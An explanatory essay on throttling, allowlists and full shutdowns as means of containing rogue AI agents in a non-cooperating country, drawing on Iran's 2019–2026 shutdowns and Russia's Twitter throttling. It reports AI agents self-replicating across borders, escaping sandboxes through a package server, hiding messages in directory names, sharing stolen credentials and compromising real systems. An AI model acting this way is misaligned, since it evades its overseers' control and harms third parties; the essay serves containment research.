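# Throttling and selective traffic filtering as alternatives to cutting a country off the internet

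## Why a country might be cut off, and what lies between full service and none

Governments can restrict a country's internet traffic by degrees. Complete disconnection, the most extreme measure, stops practically all traffic between the country and the rest of the internet. Iran's government has done this several times since 2019. Partial measures let some cross-border traffic through by design. They include throttling, which limits how fast data passes, and filters that drop certain kinds of traffic or admit only traffic to listed destinations. Governments have mostly used these tools on their own citizens, to censor news or hinder protest. More recently, researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have asked whether cutting internet links could contain an AI system that nobody controls, and the same question applies to partial measures.

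Other states might consider cutting a country off the internet if copies of a rogue AI are running on servers there and the government won't act. A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of its developers, its users and any authority. The copies work as agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. They can run commands, open web pages, send messages and rent computers. Normally the police or the owner of the data centre would switch the machines off. A country whose government refuses to act is called a non-cooperating state. Its government may doubt the foreign evidence, find the agents useful or resent foreign demands. Other states can't send technicians into the building, so unless they use force, they have to act mostly through the network.

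The doubt about evidence could be reasonable. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise in which people playing the US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies proper attribution of the attack as a key need in shaping any international response. A state that wants to restrict another country's traffic would first have to show that the copies are there.

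### What a restriction could be for

Foreign governments might want any of three things from a restriction, and a measure that serves one of them can be useless for another.

One aim is to keep model weights from crossing the border in either direction. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with it and suitable hardware can run a copy. A copy inside the country may try to install itself on servers abroad, and a copy that investigators are pursuing abroad may try to move into the country because it is the one place where nobody will switch it off.

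Another reason is to stop agents inside the country from acting abroad, such as by breaking into foreign companies' systems, buying server time or paying people to do things. These actions mostly need little data but do need access to particular foreign services.

The remaining aim is to keep copies inside the country from working with copies outside it. Even if a government can't stop either group, it may want to keep them from sharing stolen passwords or newly found software flaws.

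A restriction at the border leaves much of autonomous replication unaffected. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights out, running them on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. A border restriction directly affects copying weights to another country, and obtaining resources when the money or the servers are foreign. It has little effect on persistence, because a copy on a domestic server with a domestic power supply keeps running, and can spread to other domestic servers, whatever happens to the international links.

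### What AI systems have done so far

AI models have copied themselves from machine to machine in experiments. The most complete demonstration is in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the group Palisade Research. The researchers gave each model one prompt telling it to break into another computer, take its login details, and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it run commands. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, although it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

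In a further test, the team launched Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain moved model weights across a national border three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first prompt.

Two smaller details in the study bear on border restrictions. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, instead of copying them from its own machine. If a model is already public, a restriction can't keep its weights in the country because they are already outside it; at most it can make it harder to bring in more copies. When a model that didn't refuse reached the copying stage and then failed, it had usually run out of working memory or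 the transfer had timed out. A slow link might therefore defeat some attempts, though a more capable agent could presumably resume a broken transfer.

The targets were easy. Each had a single planted flaw and no defences, stored its login details where an intruder could find them, and was named in the prompt. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable graphics processors. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* said that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had yet done it in the wild with language models.

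The hardware requirement may not last. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in the company's tests, which were simplified and had some security steps removed. If Anthropic is right, even a government that wanted to help would struggle to find every copy.

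Models have also left test environments without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but let them reach one internal server that supplied software packages. The agents made that server send requests to the internet on their behalf. They also used it as a message board by leaving files on it for one another. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server, the agents restarted the board by writing messages in directory names. They used the board to divide up work and share stolen credentials, and in July 2026 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents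 were involved, all in separate sandboxes. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

The sandbox was in effect a very strict filter that allowed access to only one server, and the agents used that server both to get out and as a meeting place. Every partial measure on a country leaves far more than one service open. But the agents needed flaws in that server to get out, and a better-built one might have contained them.

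The lapse was one of several. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online in a British safety evaluation.

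None of this amounts to a rogue AI running on its own servers. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes breaking in and breaking out as things that have already happened, and full escape as still hypothetical but perhaps near. Copies of an AI established in a country whose government protects them would be a step beyond full escape.

### How traffic crosses a border

Data travels over the internet in packets, small blocks that usually hold at most about 1,500 bytes. Each packet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and receiver, and machines called routers read the destination address and pass the packet along. A connection is a series of packets that two computers treat as one exchange, such as a file download. In the most common kind of connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends whatever was lost. A large file can travel over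 one connection or be split across many.

The internet consists of many separate networks, each controlled by one organisation. There is no central map, so each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws its announcement and no other network offers a route to the same addresses, packets cannot reach them, even if every cable is intact.

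A country's networks connect to foreign ones at international gateways, which are the landing stations of undersea cables, cable crossings at land borders, and satellite ground stations. Some governments channel nearly all foreign traffic through a few gateways that they control, while in other countries many private companies have their own links. Gateways are the obvious place to restrict traffic, but they belong to the government or to companies under its authority. If the government refuses to act, outsiders would have to restrict traffic from the foreign end of the links.

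Most traffic today is encrypted, so equipment along the way can't read the contents. The addresses at both ends, the size and timing of the packets, and often the name of the website remain visible. Browsers commonly send that name in readable form when they open a connection. A virtual private network (VPN) hides more by wrapping all of a user's traffic in one encrypted connection to an intermediate server, so an observer at the border sees only that server's address. Deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment examines the contents or pattern of traffic, not just the addresses, to decide what to do with it. When traffic is encrypted, DPI has to rely mainly on the pattern and on whatever is still readable.

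Engineers give network speeds in bits per second but file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each, and people often confuse the two. The largest model that Air and colleagues had their agents copy was about 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes, though someone who overlooked the factor of eight would expect 20 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same file takes eleven days, while a one-kilobyte message still takes less than a hundredth of a second to send, not counting the time the signal takes to travel.

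### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

The fullest published study of network measures against a rogue AI is a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which deals with the whole internet. It examines steps that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of government. One was to shut down the internet, on the grounds that this could impede the AI's replication and the coordination of its copies. The others were nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse might damage electronics, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers.

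Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet. In one, the largest network operators would all withdraw their BGP routes at once. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but somebody would need control of nearly all of these operators, and many are outside the United States. In another, the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, would shut them down. This looks easier because nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could keep its own list of addresses, so Vermeer doubts that losing the directory would hold back a capable AI for long.

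The third way is to physically disable the exchange points where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, and Vermeer judges it impossible to disconnect everything in any useful time. But traffic is very unevenly spread, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of it. The highest-bandwidth routes would be lost first. Satellites, links within countries and private connections between companies would remain.

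That result matters for partial measures because an attempted shutdown of this kind is, in practice, a partial measure that leaves the world with low-bandwidth links in place of high-bandwidth ones. By the arithmetic above, low-bandwidth links seriously hinder moving weights but hardly hinder short messages. Vermeer doesn't make this distinction and treats the loss of bandwidth as an impediment to both replication and coordination.

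According to Vermeer, even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would still have to remove it by other means, and organise that work without the internet. The value of containment therefore depends on what can be done afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those in which regaining control is extremely costly and those in which it is impossible. Containment helps most in the first kind, where it allows time for a remedy. With a non-cooperating state, the remedy might be political, since the government could change its mind.

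Vermeer sets aside more local options, such as segmenting networks or cutting the power to data centres, but calls them probably critical parts of an overall strategy. Restricting a single country's internet is one such option. Some difficulties are smaller at that scale, because one country has far fewer links than the planet and the rest of the world can keep using the internet to organise its response. The harm to people who have nothing to do with the AI is also smaller, but it falls entirely on one population.

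### Four settings

Any restriction on a country's internet traffic limits one or more of four things: who can connect, what they can connect to, which protocols they can use, and how fast or how much data they can transfer. A protocol is the set of rules two computers follow for one type of exchange, such as loading a web page, looking up a domain name or running a VPN.

| Setting | Measures that change it | What the equipment must recognise |
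|---|---|---|
| Who may connect | Tiered access: approved users keep an open connection that others lose | The subscriber or the line |
| To where | Allowlist: a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked; or a list of forbidden ones | The destination's address or name |
| By which protocol | Protocol filter: a rule that passes or drops traffic by its type | The type of traffic, often with DPI |
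| How fast or how much | Throttling; or a per-connection cap, a limit on how much data one connection may carry before it stalls | The volume of data on a line or in a connection |

The term allowlist also covers lists of permitted users, so the first two settings can overlap. Governments often change several settings at once, for instance by slowing service for everyone except banks. The residual capacity is the data rate and the kinds of connection that remain under the restriction.

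A single figure for the drop in traffic is a poor measure of that capacity. Suppose one country keeps access to every site at a hundredth of its former speed, and another keeps its full speed but only to a few hundred listed sites. Total traffic might fall by a similar amount in both. In the slow country, an agent can still reach any foreign bank, server or copy of itself, and only large file transfers become impractically slow. In the country with the list, a 119-gigabyte file can leave at full speed if a listed site accepts uploads, but otherwise can't leave by that route.

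## Complete disconnection in practice: Iran from 2019 to 2026

Iran's complete disconnections are the best documented, so they are the obvious baseline for judging partial measures. The longest began on 28 February 2026, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes, and lasted until 26 May. Using traffic records from the network-monitoring company Kentik, Madory noted in *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) that by mid-April no national shutdown since Libya's in 2011 had lasted longer. Iran's government cut off its own population through companies and equipment it controlled. Foreign governments would control neither, so they could hardly expect to cut a country off more thoroughly.

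### Withdrawing routes or discarding packets

A government that controls its gateways can cut the country off in two ways. One is to withdraw the country's BGP announcements, which leaves foreign networks with no route to its addresses. Egypt became completely unreachable this way in January 2011.

The other method is to leave the route announcements up, so that foreign routers keep sending traffic towards the country, and have routers at the gateway discard the packets. Engineers call the rule that does this a null route, because it gives the router nowhere to send packets for certain addresses. The sender usually gets no error message. Discarding packets in one direction is enough to stop nearly all ordinary use, since most connections can't open without a reply.

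Unlike withdrawing routes, discarding packets lets a government make exceptions. As Madory explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026), Iran's authorities could give chosen users full access because the routes were still up. The gateway forwards those users' packets and discards the rest. Once a company has withdrawn its routes, no packets arrive for it to forward.

Iran has moved from the first method towards the second. The table is based on *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech. For the latest shutdown, it uses *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) by Filterwatch, a group that tracks Iranian internet policy.

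| Shutdown | What the authorities did | Domestic services |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about five days | Withdrew many routes and blocked other traffic | Mostly available |
| September 2022, nightly for about two weeks | Cut mobile networks for about 100 hours in total | Fixed lines stayed on |
| June 2025, about four days | Blocked traffic and kept the routes up | Available |
| January 2026 | Blocked traffic and kept most routes up | Also cut, until about 17 January |
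| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | Blocked traffic and kept most routes up | Available, with little disruption |

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) uses snapshots of the world's routing records to calculate what share of Iran's allocated address blocks had a route. The share is normally 80 to 88%, because operators hold some blocks in reserve or use them only within the country. In November 2019 it fell from 85.1% to 62.3% and then to 54.7%, as about 440 blocks disappeared from the records. In both 2026 shutdowns it stayed in the normal range. It was 87.6% on 5 January and 86.0% on 3 March, when the second shutdown was already under way.

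IODA calls route withdrawal the main method of 2019, but more than half of the address blocks still had routes at the lowest point, while Iranians had almost no foreign access. This suggests that blocking caused much of the disconnection even then. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also found normal routing in 2022, but that is weaker evidence because they took their snapshots at about 3:30 in the morning in Iran, outside the hours of the nightly cuts. IODA did see a small nightly dip in route announcements that year.

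The January 2026 shutdown used both methods. Internet addresses come in an older format, IPv4, and a newer one, IPv6. Iran's gateway company began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC on 8 January, and within minutes 98.5% of the country's announced IPv6 space had gone, according to *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026), which uses data from the internet company Cloudflare. Few people would have noticed, since IPv6 carried less than 1% of the traffic into Iran by volume. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (Filterwatch, 2026) suggests that the aim was to push users onto IPv4, which the state's DPI equipment handles better. IPv4 traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC and had all but stopped by 18:45, although nearly all of the IPv4 routes were still in place.

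### How deep the 2026 shutdowns went

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka combined the routing records with their own probes and a daily scan of the whole internet by the company Censys, which lists every address where a machine answers. For the probes, they repeatedly tried to connect to one address in each announced Iranian block, 4,417 addresses in all, from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York.

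Before the January shutdown, the Censys scan listed about 935,000 Iranian addresses. By 24 January it listed about 19,000, a fall of 98%. The count fell further in the second shutdown, staying mostly between 10,000 and 11,000 from 22 March to 6 April, about 1% of the level before the January shutdown. The lowest count was 9,873 on 18 March, but only about 3,700 of those addresses were responding, because Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops responding.

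The probes gave a similar result. In April, between 96.5% and 97.4% of the attempts got no reply, depending on the city. Then, within about 18 hours on 26 May, some 430 address blocks became reachable from all five cities, and the response rate rose from about 2% to about 10.5%. The routing records barely changed over the same period. The sudden rise in responses, identical from three continents, suggests that somebody lifted the blocking centrally.

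These percentages don't measure how many Iranians were online. A probe can go unanswered because nobody uses that address or because a firewall protects it, so most of the 4,417 would probably have been silent without a shutdown too. The probes also can't distinguish a null route from other kinds of filter. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute the shutdowns to null routes, but they observed only that packets vanished while the routes stayed up.

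The dates differ slightly between sources. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the January shutdown from the 8th to the 25th, while Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, end it on the 18th, when the first traffic returned. For the second shutdown, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days from 1 March, and Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) counts 88. The scan data give 1 March because 99.1% of the listed addresses had stopped answering by then. But Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026) dates the collapse in traffic to 07:06 UTC on 28 February, which better marks when people lost service. Traffic began to return at about noon UTC on 26 May, 87 days and about five hours later, or 88 days if the first and last both count.

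Routing records and scans could easily have misled outsiders about both shutdowns. Iran appeared to be online throughout in the routing records, and the scans seemed to show a recovery starting in early April, when the count began to climb from about 11,000 to 73,000. After each restoration, people had only partial service, but the scans listed more than three million Iranian addresses, 3.6 times the baseline.

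Most of those extra machines didn't exist. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent a query that devices normally use to find printers and similar equipment on a local network. Almost every address they tried in 20 blocks returned an identical 46-byte reply, including addresses that no single machine can have. They concluded that a device at Iran's gateway was producing the replies. Their finding also casts doubt on a commercial census by IPinfo, which listed academic institutions among the networks that stayed online. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no visible machines at the University of Tehran or Sharif University on at least 12 of the 14 days they examined from the period when connectivity was lowest in the second shutdown.

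Governments that cut a country off the internet to contain rogue AI would need to know whether the cutoff was holding. In Iran's case, this would have required at least two kinds of measurement, and probably traffic records as well.

### Which machines stayed reachable

A few thousand machines behind the gateway still answered day after day. The mobile operator MCCI had about 2,500 of them, and the state's fixed-line and backbone networks had several hundred more. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka describe these machines as operational infrastructure, such as the equipment that runs the mobile network. That description seems too narrow, because their own count includes 1,228 machines at HostIran, a hosting network. If any of these were rented servers that customers could still use from abroad, an agent could use them to keep in touch with copies outside the country. However, the measurements show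 only that the machines answered, not who could use them.

Other addresses that appeared to stay online had never been behind the cutoff. Databases that match addresses to countries placed them in Iran, but routing records showed that traffic to them didn't pass through Iran's gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, is the clearest case. It uses anycast, in which sites in several countries announce the same address and each packet goes to a nearby one. About 98% of observed paths to ArvanCloud avoided Iran's gateway and led to sites abroad. Four smaller groups of addresses belonged to foreign networks that hadn't used Iran's gateway even before the shutdown.

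The shutdown partly cut off SabaIdea, which runs the video site Aparat. Five of its 15 address blocks used a British content delivery network, a company that serves websites from machines around the world, and stayed reachable. The other ten relied on Iran's gateway and were subject to the shutdown.

A list of the IP addresses registered in a country doesn't reliably show which machines are there. Foreign networks that tried to cut off Iran by blocking every address registered there would also block some machines in Europe, and could miss a server in Tehran that used a foreign address.

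### One gateway company

Iran could cut itself off so quickly because nearly all of its foreign traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which supplies the country's other operators with foreign connections. IPM, a research institute that set up Iran's first internet link in the 1990s, runs a separate gateway mainly for universities. The state has some control over this gateway too, but several universities got a few hours of service through it on 9 January.

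In January, the Supreme National Security Council sent the order to TIC, according to Filterwatch. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number of visible machines fell by 98.7% at the state telecom networks, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% at mobile networks. The similar falls at separately run companies suggest that the cutoff happened at a point they all shared. In 2019, by contrast, IODA saw providers go offline at very different times.

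Even with this much central control, traffic took more than two hours to stop on 8 January, and on 28 February it stopped in two stages nearly five hours apart. The government also needed the operators' cooperation. Filterwatch reports that the authorities removed the head of Irancell, one of the main mobile operators, and industry insiders attribute this to a disagreement over how to carry out the shutdown.

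Satellite terminals bypass TIC's gateway because they link directly to a satellite. During the January shutdown, people with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shared their connections with thousands of others. In September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off the electricity instead of the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets this as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, and points out that some terminals would keep working on batteries or generators.

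### The network inside the country

Iran could keep the border closed for three months because many everyday services didn't depend on foreign connections. The state has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which links Iranian operators and services to one another and can run without connections abroad. In 2012, Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped it from servers inside Iran and found operators exchanging traffic between addresses beginning with 10. Internet standards reserve these addresses for private networks, such as those inside many offices. Routers on the public internet don't carry packets to them, so a machine with only such an address can exchange data with others in Iran but can't receive a connection from abroad.

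The domestic network worked well in the second shutdown. Iranian news agencies published lists of the services people could still use, including search engines, maps, video sites, four messaging services, software downloads and government websites.

In January, by contrast, the authorities had also cut the domestic network, text messages and even landlines. Filterwatch interprets this as a decision to put control of information ahead of everything else. IODA's later report, *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), describes it as a rushed reaction. The evidence fits haste somewhat better, because the authorities also disabled the special SIM cards that gave their own people unrestricted access. They began restoring text messages and domestic services after about a week, and left them running in the next shutdown.

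The main weakness of a border cutoff for containing rogue AI is that it leaves the domestic network running. Copies of the AI on two servers in the same country could still exchange messages, share stolen passwords and send each other model weights at domestic speeds. During the January blackout, according to Filterwatch, a decentralised messaging app carried messages for hundreds of thousands of people using servers that volunteers set up inside Iran. An agent that can run commands on a server could presumably set up the same kind of software.

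A border cutoff would still cut the copies off from their foreign servers and accounts, and they would have to work with weights already in the country. Cutting the domestic network as well would hinder them much more, if it separated the data centres from one another. Only the country's own government and operators could do that, and in this scenario they are refusing to help. Even Iran's government, which wanted the January blackout, didn't keep its domestic network down for two weeks.

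### What still got through

Neither of the 2026 shutdowns stopped all traffic. On 9 January, the day after the first one began, Cloudflare was receiving less than 0.01% of Iran's earlier peak traffic. IODA found that about 3% of the networks it probed still responded, though it couldn't rule out measurement error. More traffic remained during the second shutdown. Madory put it at less than 1% of normal traffic in mid-March, and by April it was orders of magnitude above January's level. He attributes the difference to a system of exceptions that the authorities hadn't yet put in place in January.

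Those exceptions went largely to the state and its supporters. Newsrooms, some government systems and holders of "white SIM cards" (mobile lines exempt from the restrictions) had foreign access from the first hours of the second shutdown. A government spokesperson said in March that access was for people who could "carry the voice of the government further". ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes networks of permitted accounts that published steadily on X while most Iranians were offline. From April the authorities also sold unrestricted access to approved businesses.

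A national traffic percentage doesn't show how much data one of these lines can carry. At the height of the January blackout, when the country had almost no traffic, the government adviser Mohammad Marandi had a connection fast enough to give high-quality live video interviews to foreign broadcasters. A single permitted line at 100 megabits per second could move a large model's weights across the border within hours.

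Some holders of permitted lines also shared their access with people who were not meant to have it. One of the drops that Madory saw in the remaining traffic, on 15 March, reportedly coincided with a government crackdown on permitted users. Three days earlier, ordinary internet service had come back for about 40 minutes on a major fixed-line network, apparently because the block had failed.

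## Slowing traffic and capping connections

Throttling equipment discards or delays only the packets above a set allowance, so services stay reachable but large transfers take much longer. During Iran's shutdowns of 2026, by contrast, equipment at the gateway discarded nearly every packet. Governments have used throttling to make video unwatchable, to pressure foreign companies, and to hinder protest without attracting as much attention as a shutdown. The main use of throttling against rogue AI would be to slow the movement of model weights.

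### How a rate limit works

Network equipment commonly enforces a rate limit with a method called a token bucket. The equipment keeps a count of tokens, each of which lets one byte through. It adds tokens at a steady rate, up to a maximum called the burst size. When a packet arrives and there are enough tokens to cover its length, the equipment forwards it and subtracts that many tokens. Otherwise, the packet exceeds the limit. Over any period, the most data that can pass is the burst size plus the rate multiplied by the period's length.

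Suppose the rate is 140 kilobits per second, or 17,500 bytes per second, and the burst size is 35,000 bytes. After a few seconds without traffic, a one-kilobyte message passes at the full speed of the line. A 383-kilobyte picture uses up the tokens almost at once, and the rest of it takes about 20 seconds to get through.

Equipment can either drop an excess packet, which is called policing, or hold it in a queue until enough tokens have built up, which is called shaping. Shaping drops packets only when the queue is full. It gives a smoother flow but needs memory for the waiting packets and adds delay. At the rate above, a packet that joins a queue of 35,000 bytes waits two seconds. Policing needs almost no memory, which is an advantage in equipment that handles millions of connections at once.

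Policing also makes senders slow down if they use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the common kind of connection in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. The sender limits how many unconfirmed packets can be on the way at once, and this limit is called the window. As long as everything arrives, the sender widens the window by about one packet per round trip, the time a packet takes to reach the receiver plus the time the confirmation takes to come back. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window.

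The speed therefore rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern, and its average depends on how often packets go missing. If the window peaks at W packets, it takes W/2 round trips to climb back from W/2 to W, and the sender transmits about 3W²/8 packets in that time. With one loss per climb, the loss rate p is 8/(3W²). The average window is 3W/4, which gives a formula that Matthew Mathis and colleagues published in 1997:

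speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √p)

If packets carry 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits), a round trip takes a tenth of a second and 1% of packets are lost, the speed is 1.22 × 11,680 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1), or about 1.4 megabits per second, even if the line could carry a thousand times as much. With a loss rate of 0.01%, the speed would be ten times higher.

The formula describes an older version of TCP. Newer versions recover faster from losses or rely less on them to set their speed, so they often do better than the formula predicts. The formula is also inaccurate under very low limits. At 140 kilobits per second, a connection can carry little more than one full-size packet every tenth of a second, which is too few for its speed to rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. Instead, the sender spends much of its time waiting for a timer to run out before it tries again.

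Packet loss matters much less for short messages. If 1% of packets are lost, a message that fits in one packet arrives on the first attempt 99 times in 100, and otherwise the sender resends it.

### One connection, one user or the whole border

The effect of a limit depends on both its rate and what it applies to. Suppose ten servers in a country each open 100 connections to machines abroad, and the government sets a limit of 1 megabit per second.

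| What the limit applies to | Most that the ten servers could send abroad |
|---|---|
| Each connection | 1,000 megabits per second |
| Each user (here, each server) | 10 megabits per second |
| The whole border | 1 megabit per second, minus what everyone else sends |

Only a limit on all traffic crossing the border caps the total. Other limits cap the speed of each connection or line, so the total grows with the number in use. Randomly dropping a fixed share of all packets works much like a per-connection limit, because the formula above applies to each connection separately.

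A per-user limit also requires whoever enforces it to tell users apart. A subscriber's own provider can do this because it knows which line each packet came from. A network operator abroad sees only the sender's address, which doesn't reliably identify one user, since hundreds of subscribers may share an address and a single company may hold thousands of them.

A limit on all traffic crossing the border needs no such knowledge, and in principle an operator could impose one by shutting down most of the links. But hospitals, banks and agents would then compete for the remaining capacity, and only a very low limit could guarantee a long delay. To make sure that a 119-gigabyte model file took at least 30 days to leave, even if nobody else was using the links, the whole country would have to share about 370 kilobits per second, which is practically complete disconnection. A looser limit would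 still delay the file, because agents would get only part of the capacity, but nobody could say in advance by how much.

### Iran's slowdowns of 2010 to 2013

After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, there were persistent rumours that Iran's authorities slowed the country's entire internet around protests. Anderson (2013), in *Dimming the Internet*, checked these rumours against the records of Measurement Lab, a public project that runs speed tests. Its test sends as much data as it can through a new connection for ten seconds. A popular file-sharing program included the test, so many Iranians ran it without any political purpose. For each day, Anderson calculated the national median of each user's best result. Using the best results made it harder to mistake a few bad connections for a slowdown.

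The median download speed fell by 77% between 30 November 2011 and 15 August 2012, and by 69% between 4 October and 22 November 2012, a period that began with protests over the collapse of the currency. Anderson's method also flagged eight or nine shorter episodes from 2010 onwards, some of which are probably false alarms.

The best evidence that the two long slowdowns were deliberate is that delay didn't rise. Congestion would have made packets wait in queues, lengthening round trips as speeds fell, but Anderson found no such relationship. The steady delay also fits policing better than shaping, because shaping holds packets in a queue too. Damaged cables don't explain the drop either. An attack on a gas pipeline damaged a link through Turkey during the October slowdown, but speeds stayed within the range they had already fallen to.

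Anderson couldn't establish whether the slowing happened at the international gateway or inside each provider's network. Former employees of Iranian providers said orders came by phone or fax, and some smaller companies delayed or only partly complied because they feared losing customers. If that is right, the Iranian government relied on many private companies to slow traffic, even though it had a near-monopoly on foreign links.

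### Russia's slowdown of Twitter

Unlike Iran, which had slowed all traffic, Russia slowed a single service. On 10 March 2021 the regulator Roskomnadzor announced that it was throttling Twitter on all mobile services and half of fixed lines because the company hadn't removed posts that the regulator considered illegal. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) began measuring the throttling within hours and worked out how the equipment operated, as they report in *Throttling Twitter*.

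The researchers had access to eight connections in Russia, seven of them throttled. On the unthrottled one, they downloaded a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter and recorded the traffic. They then replayed the recording between each throttled connection and a server at their own university. Only the server's address differed from the real download. For comparison, they replayed a version with every bit of the contents inverted, so that it contained nothing the throttling equipment could recognise.

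The faithful replay slowed to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, whether the data was entering or leaving Russia. The university's server had nothing to do with Twitter, so the equipment must have been reacting to the contents of the packets rather than the address. Xue and colleagues blanked out parts of the recording and narrowed the trigger down to the website's name in the opening message of an encrypted connection, where it is normally readable. They then tried the names of the 100,000 most popular websites in that message. Only twitter.com and t.co, Twitter's link-shortening domain, set off the throttling. Nearly 600 other names were blocked completely.

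The equipment used policing, which drops packets that exceed a speed limit. When the researchers compared the packets sent with those received, the excess packets were missing, leaving gaps in delivery more than five times as long as a normal round trip. One mobile network instead shaped all its customers' uploads to about 130 kilobits per second, whatever the site, possibly as part of the tariff. Its speed graph was a smooth curve, whereas policing produced a sawtooth.

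To locate the devices, the researchers used a counter in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass. They sent the trigger with the counter set to one router, then two, and so on, and noted the setting at which the slowing began. On all seven connections, the devices were within the first five steps from the user. On the two providers where the researchers could trace the steps, the device was inside the provider's own network. Because of this position, the devices also slowed connections between two computers in Russia if they carried Twitter's name. Roskomnadzor controls these DPI devices directly, although they are in private companies' networks.

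The throttling had no effect on connections opened from abroad. Xue and colleagues sent the trigger from outside the country to 1,297 Russian servers that return whatever they receive, and saw no slowing. This hardly mattered for Twitter, because users in Russia open the connections. A measure against rogue AI would have to cover connections opened from either side, since a copy of the AI abroad could open the connection itself.

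The first version of the rule also slowed unrelated sites, including microsoft.com and reddit.com, because it applied to any name containing "t.co". Roskomnadzor's engineers corrected this after about a day, but a similarly loose rule for names ending in "twitter.com" stayed in place until around 2 April. The regulator had said that it was slowing only audio, video and pictures, but it was also slowing an address that supplies code Twitter needs to work. One provider, OBIT, had to route traffic around the throttling devices for about two days to end an outage.

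Twitter removed 91% of the posts in question, and on 17 May Roskomnadzor lifted the throttling on fixed lines but kept it on mobile networks. The throttling had worked by putting pressure on a company that wanted to keep its Russian users. Agents have no such reason to give in, so throttling would have to work against them by physically keeping data from moving.

Russia throttled Twitter again from 26 February 2022, two days after it invaded Ukraine. According to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022), which uses tests run by volunteers, the throttling stopped on all networks at about 08:00 UTC on 4 March and blocking replaced it. The simultaneous change suggests that the regulator made it centrally.

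### YouTube from 2024

YouTube was harder to block than Twitter. It had more than 90 million monthly users in Russia. It also shares infrastructure with other Google services, including the Android system on most Russian phones, according to *Throttling of YouTube Shows That Russia Is Getting Better at Online Censorship* (Epifanova, 2025). Roskomnadzor began slowing it in July 2024 instead of blocking it. Alexander Khinshtein, a senior member of parliament, said speeds would fall by up to 70% and that the target was the company, not Russian users.

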